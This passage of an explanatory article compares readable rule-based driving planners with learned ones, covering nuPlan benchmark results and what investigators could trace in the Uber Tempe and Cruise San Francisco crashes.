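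With 4,443 prototypes and the seven most useful inputs, the rules agreed with the network on 98.94% of decisions. That is too many prototypes for a person to read, so the researchers merged neighbouring ones that led to the same action. The resulting 81 groups agreed with the network on 97.88% of decisions. Each group uses seven inputs, so a reader still has 567 conditions to check.

The percentages look better than they are, because 85% of the network's decisions were to maintain speed. A model with the single rule "always maintain speed" would agree with the network 85% of the time, and would sooner or later hit a slower vehicle. The merging did most of its damage to rare actions:

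| Action | Share of decisions | Agreement, 4,443 prototypes | Agreement, 81 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | 84.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Brake | 2.3% | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Brake hard | 1.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Change left and brake | 0.1% | 92.7% | 72.0% |

Simplifying the rules reduced agreement most for hard braking, where a mistake would be most dangerous. The 81 groups missed almost one hard brake in five. Hard braking is so rare that a model could miss every instance and lose less than two points of overall agreement. The inputs contained enough information to do better, since a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is also hard to read, matched 98.1% of the hard brakes.

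### Why agreement doesn't measure safety

Soares and colleagues measured agreement between the rules and the network in situations that the network's own driving had produced. If the rules drove the car and failed to brake once, the car would end up closer to the vehicle ahead than the network would have allowed. Few prototypes, if any, would resemble that situation, so the next decision could be worse. The researchers never let the rules drive, so the rules' crash rate is unknown.

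Rules that copy a network perfectly would also copy its faults. If the network brakes too late for a car that cuts in, the rules will too, though an engineer might notice the fault more easily in the rules. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations still applies as long as the network drives the car.

The same group's *Actively Semi-Supervised Deep Rule-based Classifier Applied to Adverse Driving Scenarios* compares rules with a deep network at recognising road conditions such as night or snow. The rules were 99.02% accurate and the network 99.51%, a difference of about one image in 200. The rules took 3 seconds to train, compared with 14 minutes for the network. But a rule such as "if the image resembles this one, then it is daylight" measures resemblance using 4,096 numbers that come from the same kind of network. The experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost by making only the last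 step readable.

### How nuPlan scores driving

In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices change what happens next. The best-known benchmark of this kind is nuPlan, which uses about 1,300 hours of recorded driving from four cities. The simulator sets up a scene from a recording, and the planner drives for 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive version, the other vehicles respond to the planner's car.

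The score runs from 0 to 100. The simulator takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and compliance with speed limits, then multiplies it by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making no progress. Most of these penalties reduce the scene's score to zero. Planners receive exact positions and a detailed map, so perception errors don't affect the score.

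The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap ahead and s* a safety margin. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the vehicle nears its target speed. Suppose the car in the cut-in scene is at its target speed of 25 m/s, with a safety margin of 40 m and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². With a gap of 20 m, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 2² = −4, so the car brakes at 4 m/s².

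### The rule-based winner of 2023

In 2023, most research on learned planners compared them only with one another. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) also tested the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 14 types. In reactive traffic, IDM scored 77 and the best of the established learned planners scored 72.

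They then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It follows the centre of a lane and considers 15 candidate paths, which combine five target speeds with three sideways positions. With a speed limit of 90 km/h, the target speeds would be 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 km/h. PDM-Closed assumes that everyone else will keep their present speed and direction, simulates each candidate for 4 seconds, and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. It chooses the candidate with the highest score, but makes an emergency stop if that path would lead to a collision within 2 seconds. An engineer can list all 15 scores to see why the planner chose that path.

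A version of this planner beat 24 other teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It included a network that adjusted only the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller did not use. The researchers added the network to raise a separate score for predicting what the human driver had done. When they let it adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

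Dauner and colleagues also found that good prediction and good driving can conflict. A small network scored 86 for predicting human drivers' paths and 54 for driving, while IDM scored 38 and 77. In closed-loop tests, the network's small errors accumulated until the car left the road. This is a good reason not to treat Soares and colleagues' 97.88% as a driving score.

The 2023 result had limits. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes, and its method of scoring candidates closely resembled the benchmark's. It was never tested in unfamiliar cities, and the IDM traffic around it was unrealistically passive.

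### Who leads in 2026

Learned planners have since slightly overtaken PDM-Closed on Val14. This table combines results from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). InterPlan is a harder set of 80 scenes with roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and dense traffic.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | Val14, non-reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
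| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.19 | – | 70.87 |
| Mosaic | Network and rules | 94.18 | 95.56 | 54.10 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – | – |
| FlowDrive with rules | Network and rules | 92.96 | 94.81 | 44.05 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | Network and rules | 92.90 | 94.26 | – |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Rules | 92.28 | – | 42.00 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 92.84 | 41.23 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Rules | 91.60 | – | 63.66 |
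| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 91.21 | 36.96 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.38 | 89.87 | 24.71 |

In reactive traffic, TerraZero and Mosaic are effectively tied, with a difference of 0.01. Over 1,118 scenes, that difference adds up to about a ninth of the full score for one scene, while their 2-point lead over PDM-Closed adds up to about 23 full scores. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reproduced PDM-Closed's published scores to within 0.01, so differences between laboratories probably don't explain that lead. Mosaic leads in non-reactive traffic, where Wu and colleagues report no result.

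The two leaders work very differently. TerraZero is a fairly small network that Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition trained by self-play, which means it learned by trial and error in simulated traffic that included copies of itself. Its training used no examples of human driving. No rule-based planner checks or replaces its choices during the test, so a planner no longer needs rules while driving to get a top score.

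Planners that imitate people still depend on rules. Diffusion Planner, for example, gradually refines random noise into a path like those in its training data. Rule-based post-processing raises its reactive score by more than 10 points and FlowDrive's by almost 8. Without post-processing, both score well below PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner.

TerraZero's training may have suited the test. Some of the simulated traffic it trained in followed IDM, as nuPlan's reactive vehicles do. It also trained with roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes resemble this training. Such training is legitimate and may be the main advantage of self-play, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how TerraZero would handle situations that nobody thought to simulate.

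Wu and colleagues also criticise SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, because no single version does well on both Val14 and InterPlan. This is harsh given their own figures. Going from 15 to 60 candidates lowers SPDM's Val14 score by 0.68 points and raises its InterPlan score by more than 21. The 60-candidate version trails TerraZero by 7 points on InterPlan, equivalent to about six scenes out of 80.

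None of the rule-based planners in the table is a linguistic model. They use formulas, candidate paths and weighted scores, which an engineer can inspect but a passenger probably couldn't follow. The table therefore compares hand-written planners with learned ones, and fuzzy rules with fewer inputs might do worse.

### What the rules add to a network

Le Large and colleagues measured what the rules in Mosaic contribute. At each step, PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive both propose a path. Both paths go through the same check, which rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within 2 seconds. A scoring formula then chooses from the paths that pass, and if neither does, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

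Each planner on its own, with its original safety check, caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenes. Mosaic caused 16 with the common check and 40 without it. FlowDrive caused 15 with the common check and no second planner. The safety gain therefore came from the check, while using two planners mainly improved the overall score. Le Large and colleagues blame ten of Mosaic's 16 collisions on faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin just before an unavoidable crash.

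Engineers can see which path Mosaic rejected and how the others scored, but not why FlowDrive's network proposed a particular path. When the two planners' paths scored equally, which happened in 53% of steps, Mosaic chose the network's.

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) comes closer to measuring how explanations affect driving performance. It introduces a diffusion planner that explains its plans in terms of driving rules, and compares it with the ordinary Diffusion Planner. On Val14, the new planner scored slightly lower (81.4 compared with 82.7) because it made less progress, although it did better on collisions. On a harder set, it scored higher (70.6 compared with 68.9). Both planners scored far below PDM-Closed on Val14.

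### Where harder traffic reverses the result

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that a planner can nearly solve Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions. They selected 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings that require more interaction, such as merges and turns across oncoming traffic, and another 1,000 at random. They compared PDM-Closed with their own self-play network, and with a hybrid that hands control to the network only when all 15 of PDM-Closed's candidates score zero. In IDM traffic, the results were:

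| Scenes | PDM-Closed | Self-play network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| InterPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Waymo, random | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| Waymo, interactive | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, performs much better than the network in routine traffic but much worse in interactive scenes, where it tends to wait for a gap that never comes while the network drives more assertively. Combining the two works better than either alone in all four sets.

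This self-play network scored 67 on Val14, 27 points below TerraZero's 94. That gap between two self-play networks is far larger than the one between the best learned and rule-based planners. Distelzweig and colleagues gave the network a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and its driving was uncomfortable. It also adapted too closely to its training partners. It rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high in IDM traffic.

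A "hard" test can be harder for one kind of planner than another. The nuPlan test set Test14-hard consists largely of scenes that PDM-Closed had failed. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a purely rule-based planner that scored 80.5 on this set in reactive traffic, 5 points more than PDM-Closed, mainly because it could change lanes and plan a new route. Many of the failures therefore came from missing abilities that engineers could add as rules.

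This selection also affects averages. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its diffusion planner averaged 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. But its reported gains imply that the planner scored 5 points lower than PDM-Closed in reactive Val14 traffic. Its higher average probably comes from the non-reactive version of the hard set, where PDM-Closed scored 65.

Unfamiliar places can be hard for imitation planners. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), Diffusion Planner's non-reactive score fell from 89.9 on Val14 to 37.5 in new cities. Every planner tested, including the rule-based PDM-Closed, failed in some extremely crowded scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners in simulated roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos. PDM-Closed beat purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points there, but it scored only 53, and a hybrid planner did better. These tests do not settle how TerraZero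 would perform, because the planners that did badly had learned by imitation.

### Two planners with the same imperfect perception

The nuPlan tests give planners exact positions, which real cars don't have. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced only the planner inside UniAD, an end-to-end network from 2023. Sixteen textbook planners received the objects, forecasts and road outlines that UniAD's perception produced, but no detailed map. They drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from real drives and adds other cars.

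Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It first searches for a path that a car could physically steer along, then adjusts the steering and speed to minimise a total penalty, which includes terms for discomfort, slow progress and closeness to other vehicles. An engineer can read these terms and their weights but cannot follow the numerical search by hand.

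The textbook planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict the turn. Both planners used the same perception, so Look could also separate some planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

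Luck is unlikely to explain the gain. Choosing the best of sixteen planners after the test could exaggerate it, but Look tuned them on another dataset, and the second-best scored 41.0. Caution doesn't explain the gain either, since it was largest where both planners drove at nearly the same speed.

However, Look's experiment supports rules only over the planner in UniAD, an old system, and not over the best current networks. WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenes. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), also a learned system, has a score of 54.7 in Look's comparison, though in a different version of the test and with the end of the recorded route as its goal.

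### Decision trees written by a language model

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, used OpenAI's o3-mini language model to write driving rules. The model first writes tactics in ordinary language, such as changing lanes when the car ahead is close and the gap is shrinking quickly, then turns them into a decision tree in code. After a simulated collision, it examines the last few seconds, attributes the fault to the tactic or the code, and suggests a correction.

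The researchers tested the trees in a simple highway simulator with five actions and one decision per second. They compared ADRD with a reinforcement-learning network and with DiLu, which consults the language model before every decision. These are the average seconds of safe driving over 20 runs:

| Traffic | Reinforcement learning | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 lanes | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 |
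| Hard, 5 lanes | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 |
| Extreme, 6 lanes | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 |

ADRD did best at every level, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. If the standard deviation of the times was about equal to their average, as it is when crashes happen at random, the averages for DiLu and ADRD in normal traffic would each be uncertain by about 5 seconds. ADRD's 2-second lead over DiLu could then easily be chance.

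The difference in speed is much more convincing. DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds per decision, while a finished ADRD tree took less than a millionth of a second. In the cut-in scene, with 4 seconds to a collision, DiLu would not produce its first decision in time. ADRD uses the language model only to write the rules, so the model's slowness doesn't delay decisions on the road.

The reinforcement-learning network was a weak baseline. It had two layers of 128 neurons and trained for 90,000 steps, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues trained theirs for about a million times as many. The smaller training run's poor result is little evidence of what self-play could achieve in the same simulator.

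The trees also became harder to read as traffic grew denser. With an aggressive driving style, the deepest branch grew from 10 levels in light traffic to 34 in denser traffic, so a reviewer might have to follow 34 steps to explain one decision. All the traffic in the performance test was denser still. People can read each condition in such a tree, but the tree is far larger than the cut-in model, which has four rules.

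### Fuzzy networks for lane changes

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Lane-Change* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, Beijing Institute of Technology, 2025) describes a deep network with built-in fuzzy rules. The network learns separate membership functions for different driving styles, so the same gap could count as short for a cautious driver and ample for an aggressive one. It also estimates "traffic tension" from the interactions between nearby vehicles and the risk around them. The fuzzy rules are meant to let engineers trace each lane-change decision.

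The abstract claims state-of-the-art performance on several public highway and urban datasets but names no competing models and gives no scores. The abstract of *Social Cascade FNN* (2023), an earlier fuzzy network from the same institute, also claims better results than existing methods on two datasets without giving figures. A person can check "traffic tension" only by following the calculation behind it, even though the term sounds readable.

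A doctoral thesis by Yahyazadeh Rineh (2025), *Enhancing Discretionary Lane Change Decision Models Based On Fuzzy Inference Systems*, measured more directly how simplifying the rules affects performance. Reducing the number of grades for relative speed from six to four had little effect on the model's lane-change decisions, but reducing it to two made performance noticeably worse. With three such inputs and a rule for every combination of grades, going from six grades to four for each input would cut the number of rules from 216 to 64, so designers may be able to remove many rules before they lose much accuracy.

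### Why these gaps have no meaningful average

Averaging these results would be misleading, even within one study. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, the rule-based PDM-Closed beat the self-play network by 25 points on Val14 but lost by 21 in the interactive Waymo scenes. The average is a 2-point lead for PDM-Closed, which doesn't reflect how the planners compared in either kind of traffic. The two scores also use different formulas.

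The studies measure performance differently. Soares and colleagues counted matching decisions, Zeng and colleagues measured seconds before a crash, and nuPlan combines safety with progress and comfort. Some planners received exact positions, while others worked from camera images. The learned planners used for comparison also vary in strength, from the small network in the ADRD study to TerraZero.

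Researchers don't agree on which planners are rule-based. *TerraTransfer++* gives 92.28 as the best earlier score for an imitation planner on Val14. In Wu and colleagues' table, that score belongs to SPDM, which they list as rule-based. Anyone who pooled results by type could therefore count the same planner as either learned or rule-based.

The benefit of readability is even less certain than its drawback. Soares, Le Large and Zeng and their colleagues all describe their systems as interpretable or explainable, but none tested this on people. A simple test would be to give engineers the rules and some new traffic scenes, then record how often they correctly predict the car's action and how long they take. Cutting Soares and colleagues' 4,443 prototypes to 81 groups made the rules miss more hard brakes, and without such a test, nobody knows whether it also made them easier to understand.

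## What investigators could trace after two crashes

Supporters expect readable models to be especially useful after a crash, when an investigator has to explain one decision. Two well-documented crashes can test this. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Neither car used a fuzzy model, but both sorted what they detected into named categories and chose actions in explicit steps, which their computers logged.

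### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 71 km/h. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a playback of the car's data from Uber. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

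| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
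| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each label determined how the system expected the object to move. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The system therefore treated the woman as a new object, with no past movement, at least seven times.

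The discarded positions were enough to predict the crash. The woman was about 3 m from the median when the radar first detected her, and about 6 m from it 1.7 seconds later. At that pace she would be about 13 m from the median when the SUV arrived, which put her in the SUV's lane, about 10 to 14 m from the median. This is a rough calculation from the road widths in the NTSB's report, but it needs only two positions and no label.

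Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough on its own. At 3.9 seconds, the label had stayed the same long enough to provide a short history, but the system still predicted that she would travel along the lane because it had labeled her a vehicle.

A rule about time to collision (TTC) would not have helped either. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system did not place her in the SUV's path, so it had no TTC to calculate. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

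### The second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid build-up of braking. The system then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning during the pause.

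When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. In such cases the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gently, not to brake hard to make the impact less severe. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference to the impact, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full braking of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds. Assuming no delay in the brakes, the logged speeds imply that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h. Braking immediately with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to about 37 km/h. Outsiders can work this out because the NTSB published the limits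 as well as the timeline.

### Findings that needed the labels

The NTSB drew on several kinds of evidence, and only some of its findings depended on named categories or logged decision steps:

| Finding | Main evidence | Needed logged categories or steps? |
|---|---|---|
| The system lost the woman's earlier positions | Labels, predicted paths and Uber's description of the design | Yes |
| The system held back from braking for one second | Logged steps | Yes |
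| The operator was looking at a phone | Cabin video and streaming records | No |
| Uber rarely checked on its operators | Interviews with supervisors | No |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash | Simulations and track tests | No |

The NTSB gave more weight to the findings in the lower rows. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The operator had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

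Ordinary records were also enough to resolve a factual dispute. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events. The tablet's log recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

The labels helped connect the technical failure to the company's decisions. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. Yet the system did not assign such people the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB could therefore criticise Uber for failing to manage a foreseeable limitation, rather than only observe that the car had braked too late.

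Investigators could trace the decision from the label "bicycle" onwards, but the log did not show why the system chose each label from the sensor data. The NTSB writes that because the woman was away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Elsewhere in its report, it describes the system as able to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and predict their movement from their speed, provided that the label stayed constant. The bicycle, the darkness or the angle could also have affected the choice of label.

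Investigators also relied on Uber for the labels. Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo representative belonged to the NTSB's working group on the automation. Investigators checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. Volvo's recorders contained no labels, so investigators could not check Uber's labels the same way.

US law bars parties from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. Anyone who wanted to use the label changes in such a suit would have to establish them from other evidence.

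### How the categories contributed to the crash

The categories that made the failure traceable also helped to cause it. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues that a proper search for hazards would have shown that the categories were unsuitable, since pedestrians away from crossings are well-known vulnerable road users. This is a strong criticism because an engineer could have read the list of categories and goals, without any crash data, and asked what would happen to a person in the middle of the road.

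Fuzzy categories might have avoided the repeated resets. If the system had classified the woman as both a pedestrian and a bicycle, each to degree 0.5, a small change in those degrees would not necessarily have made it treat her as a new object. But blending the predictions could have introduced another error, because the average of walking across a road and cycling along it is a diagonal path, which she was not taking.

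Uber fixed how its software used an object's category to predict its path. The later software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

Uber checked the changes by running the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber said this would have prevented the crash. The result is encouraging, but the new version contained other changes too, so the simulation does not show which repair mattered. A fuller test would add one change at a time and replay the same data.

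### Two wrong labels in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 6 m.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of the review, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent traced the second movement to the robotaxi's software, which had classified the collision as a side impact even though the woman was in front of the car and then underneath it.

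The software used that label to choose the car's next manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how it chose between pulling over and staying still, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, the side-impact label led the car to stop in the outermost lane, whereas the correct label would have led to an emergency stop on the spot.

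The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong instruction should not have made it move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software classified the car's position as not yet acceptable for stopping. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor and not a leading cause in its own summary, which may understate the error's importance. Exponent found that the car's real position met the requirement for stopping. This suggests that a correct map could have prevented the dragging despite the wrong collision label.

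Exponent could also explain much of the first mistake. In a passage that The Autopian quotes, it reports that just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore wrongly estimated her position and where the car had hit her.

Like Uber's system in Tempe, Cruise's had trouble consistently classifying the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Exponent concluded that this did not affect what happened after the collision, because the software treated everything except vehicles like a pedestrian. This broader category protected Cruise's system from one of the errors that had affected Uber's, but it also meant the car would sometimes be as careful around a cardboard box as around a person.

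The robotaxi eventually stopped without recognising that anyone was trapped, although the woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. One wheel was spinning against her legs, and the mismatch between wheel speeds put the car into a degraded mode that stopped it. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to about 30 m.

### Repairing the label or the rule

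Because the faulty step had been identified, engineers had at least two possible repairs. They could improve the estimate of where a collision had occurred, or change the rule so that the car stayed still after hitting a person from any direction. The second repair would work even if the sensors detected only a leg. Koopman goes further and argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit.

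Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. It reported that the new version would have kept the car still in this crash, but the recall document does not specify whether the company changed the label, the rule or both. Outsiders therefore know where the fault was but cannot tell whether the repair covers similar cases.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the fault could recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven just over five million miles by then. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5% to 39%. One early crash doesn't disprove the estimate, but it is a reason to be wary of the figure of one per 100 million miles.

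The recall did not cover everything the logs had revealed. In November 2023 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Cruise for more information about how its cars behaved near pedestrians (*Information Request ID PE23018-02*, 2023). NHTSA's document closing the investigation describes the recall as concerning behaviour after a collision, but Koopman's criticisms also cover the seconds before it.

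### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

The robotaxi hit the woman 4.8 seconds after its system had recorded predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The system checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, but not whether the two might hit each other. Investigators could identify this gap in the design, as with the missing goal in Tempe.

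The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking by then, but it requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. A typical human driver would have needed more than a second to react, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable person would probably have hit her too.

One sentence in the review's conclusions suggests that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, which left more than two seconds to request braking in time. The suggestion conflicts with Exponent's own calculation, unless the system could not have reacted for a reason the review does not disclose. Koopman also concludes that stopping in time was physically possible.

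### Missing records, withheld records and unreadable reasoning

Investigators of the Cruise crash lacked some facts because nobody had recorded them. According to Fortune (2024), they reconstructed nearly every detail but could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen. According to notes from earlier interviews, one remote worker saw the woman thrown onto the hood and another saw the car already pulling over. By the time the law firm learned of these two people, Cruise had carried out mass layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. A more readable driving system would not have shown what the remote staff saw.

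Other facts are on record but not public. Cruise removed confidential business information from page after page of Exponent's review, so outsiders can follow the named steps in the published conclusions but can't check most of the analysis behind them. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

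A full video of the crash was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify Cruise's staff until 6:28. In the meantime, the communications team had drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, yet the company's representatives did not point it out to the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

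The clearest example of unreadable reasoning comes from earlier in the same trip. As the woman first walked across the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h. A machine-learning model had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. The log contains the prediction, but the published material does not explain how the model made it. Koopman judges the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules on approaching people in crosswalks. That judgement requires only the car's speed and the woman's position, so an investigator could reach it even if a single network had controlled the whole car.

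### Replaying a crash through an opaque network

An end-to-end system such as Tesla's does not have to produce a label like "side impact" to log. Investigators could still compare the recorded video with the car's speed, steering and braking to establish that the car braked too late, or moved after hitting someone. The evidence about Uber's operator and supervisors would have been just as strong if a single network had been driving.

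Engineers could learn more by replaying a crash. If the manufacturer had kept the sensor data, the exact version of the network and any memory it carried from one moment to the next, they could run the crash again and check whether the output was the same. They could then change one thing at a time. For the Tempe crash, they could remove the bicycle, brighten the scene or move the woman to a crosswalk. If the network braked for her without the bicycle but not with it, they would have good evidence that the bicycle had affected the decision. The same experiment on Uber's classifier could have helped explain why it chose the label "bicycle", which investigators could not learn from the log.

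Volvo also tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, by simulating 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a motorised dummy and a bicycle, and also found that a standard Volvo would avoid the dummy or slow down considerably. Neither result depends on understanding how the braking system reached its decisions.

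Replay has limits that engineers can avoid when they can read the rule. If the new software brakes earlier than the original did, the car is no longer where it was in the recording, and engineers have to simulate the rest of the scene. Replays also test only the variations someone thought to try. Engineers could have tested hundreds of crossings on an opaque version of Uber's system and found that it often braked late for people with bicycles, without discovering that it discarded their earlier positions.

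Uber's engineers could repair the fault by changing the instruction that discarded those positions, and the change would apply to every object whose label switched. The developers of an end-to-end network would probably add examples of similar crossings and retrain it. They would then have to replay the crash and many other recordings, because retraining that corrected this mistake could also have changed the car's behaviour elsewhere.

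## Learned systems that state reasons or are checked by rules

Engineers can use a learned network to drive and still try to make the system partly readable. Some train the network to explain in ordinary sentences why it is about to brake or steer. Others leave the network opaque and check each of its plans against a rule that people can read. In the example scene, where another car has cut in 20 m ahead, the first kind of network might write "slow down because a vehicle has merged into our lane". A rule-based check would reject any plan that left too little room to stop.

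### From camera images to a sentence and a path

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images, writes text and outputs actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are among the best documented for driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them to write its reasons. This model combines two networks. A language model receives the car's recent motion and images from two front cameras, and writes a short piece of reasoning, one fragment of a word at a time. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and steering, one pair for each tenth of a second.

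As the language model processes the images and writes its reasoning, it builds up a store of internal values. The action expert reads the whole store to produce the path, so both the images and the written reasoning can influence the path, but nothing in this design forces the action expert to use the reasoning.

### Who wrote the reasons in the training data

NVIDIA's engineers used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. About 700,000 short video segments came with a written reason. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reasons, and the engineers wanted people to write or check about a tenth of them.

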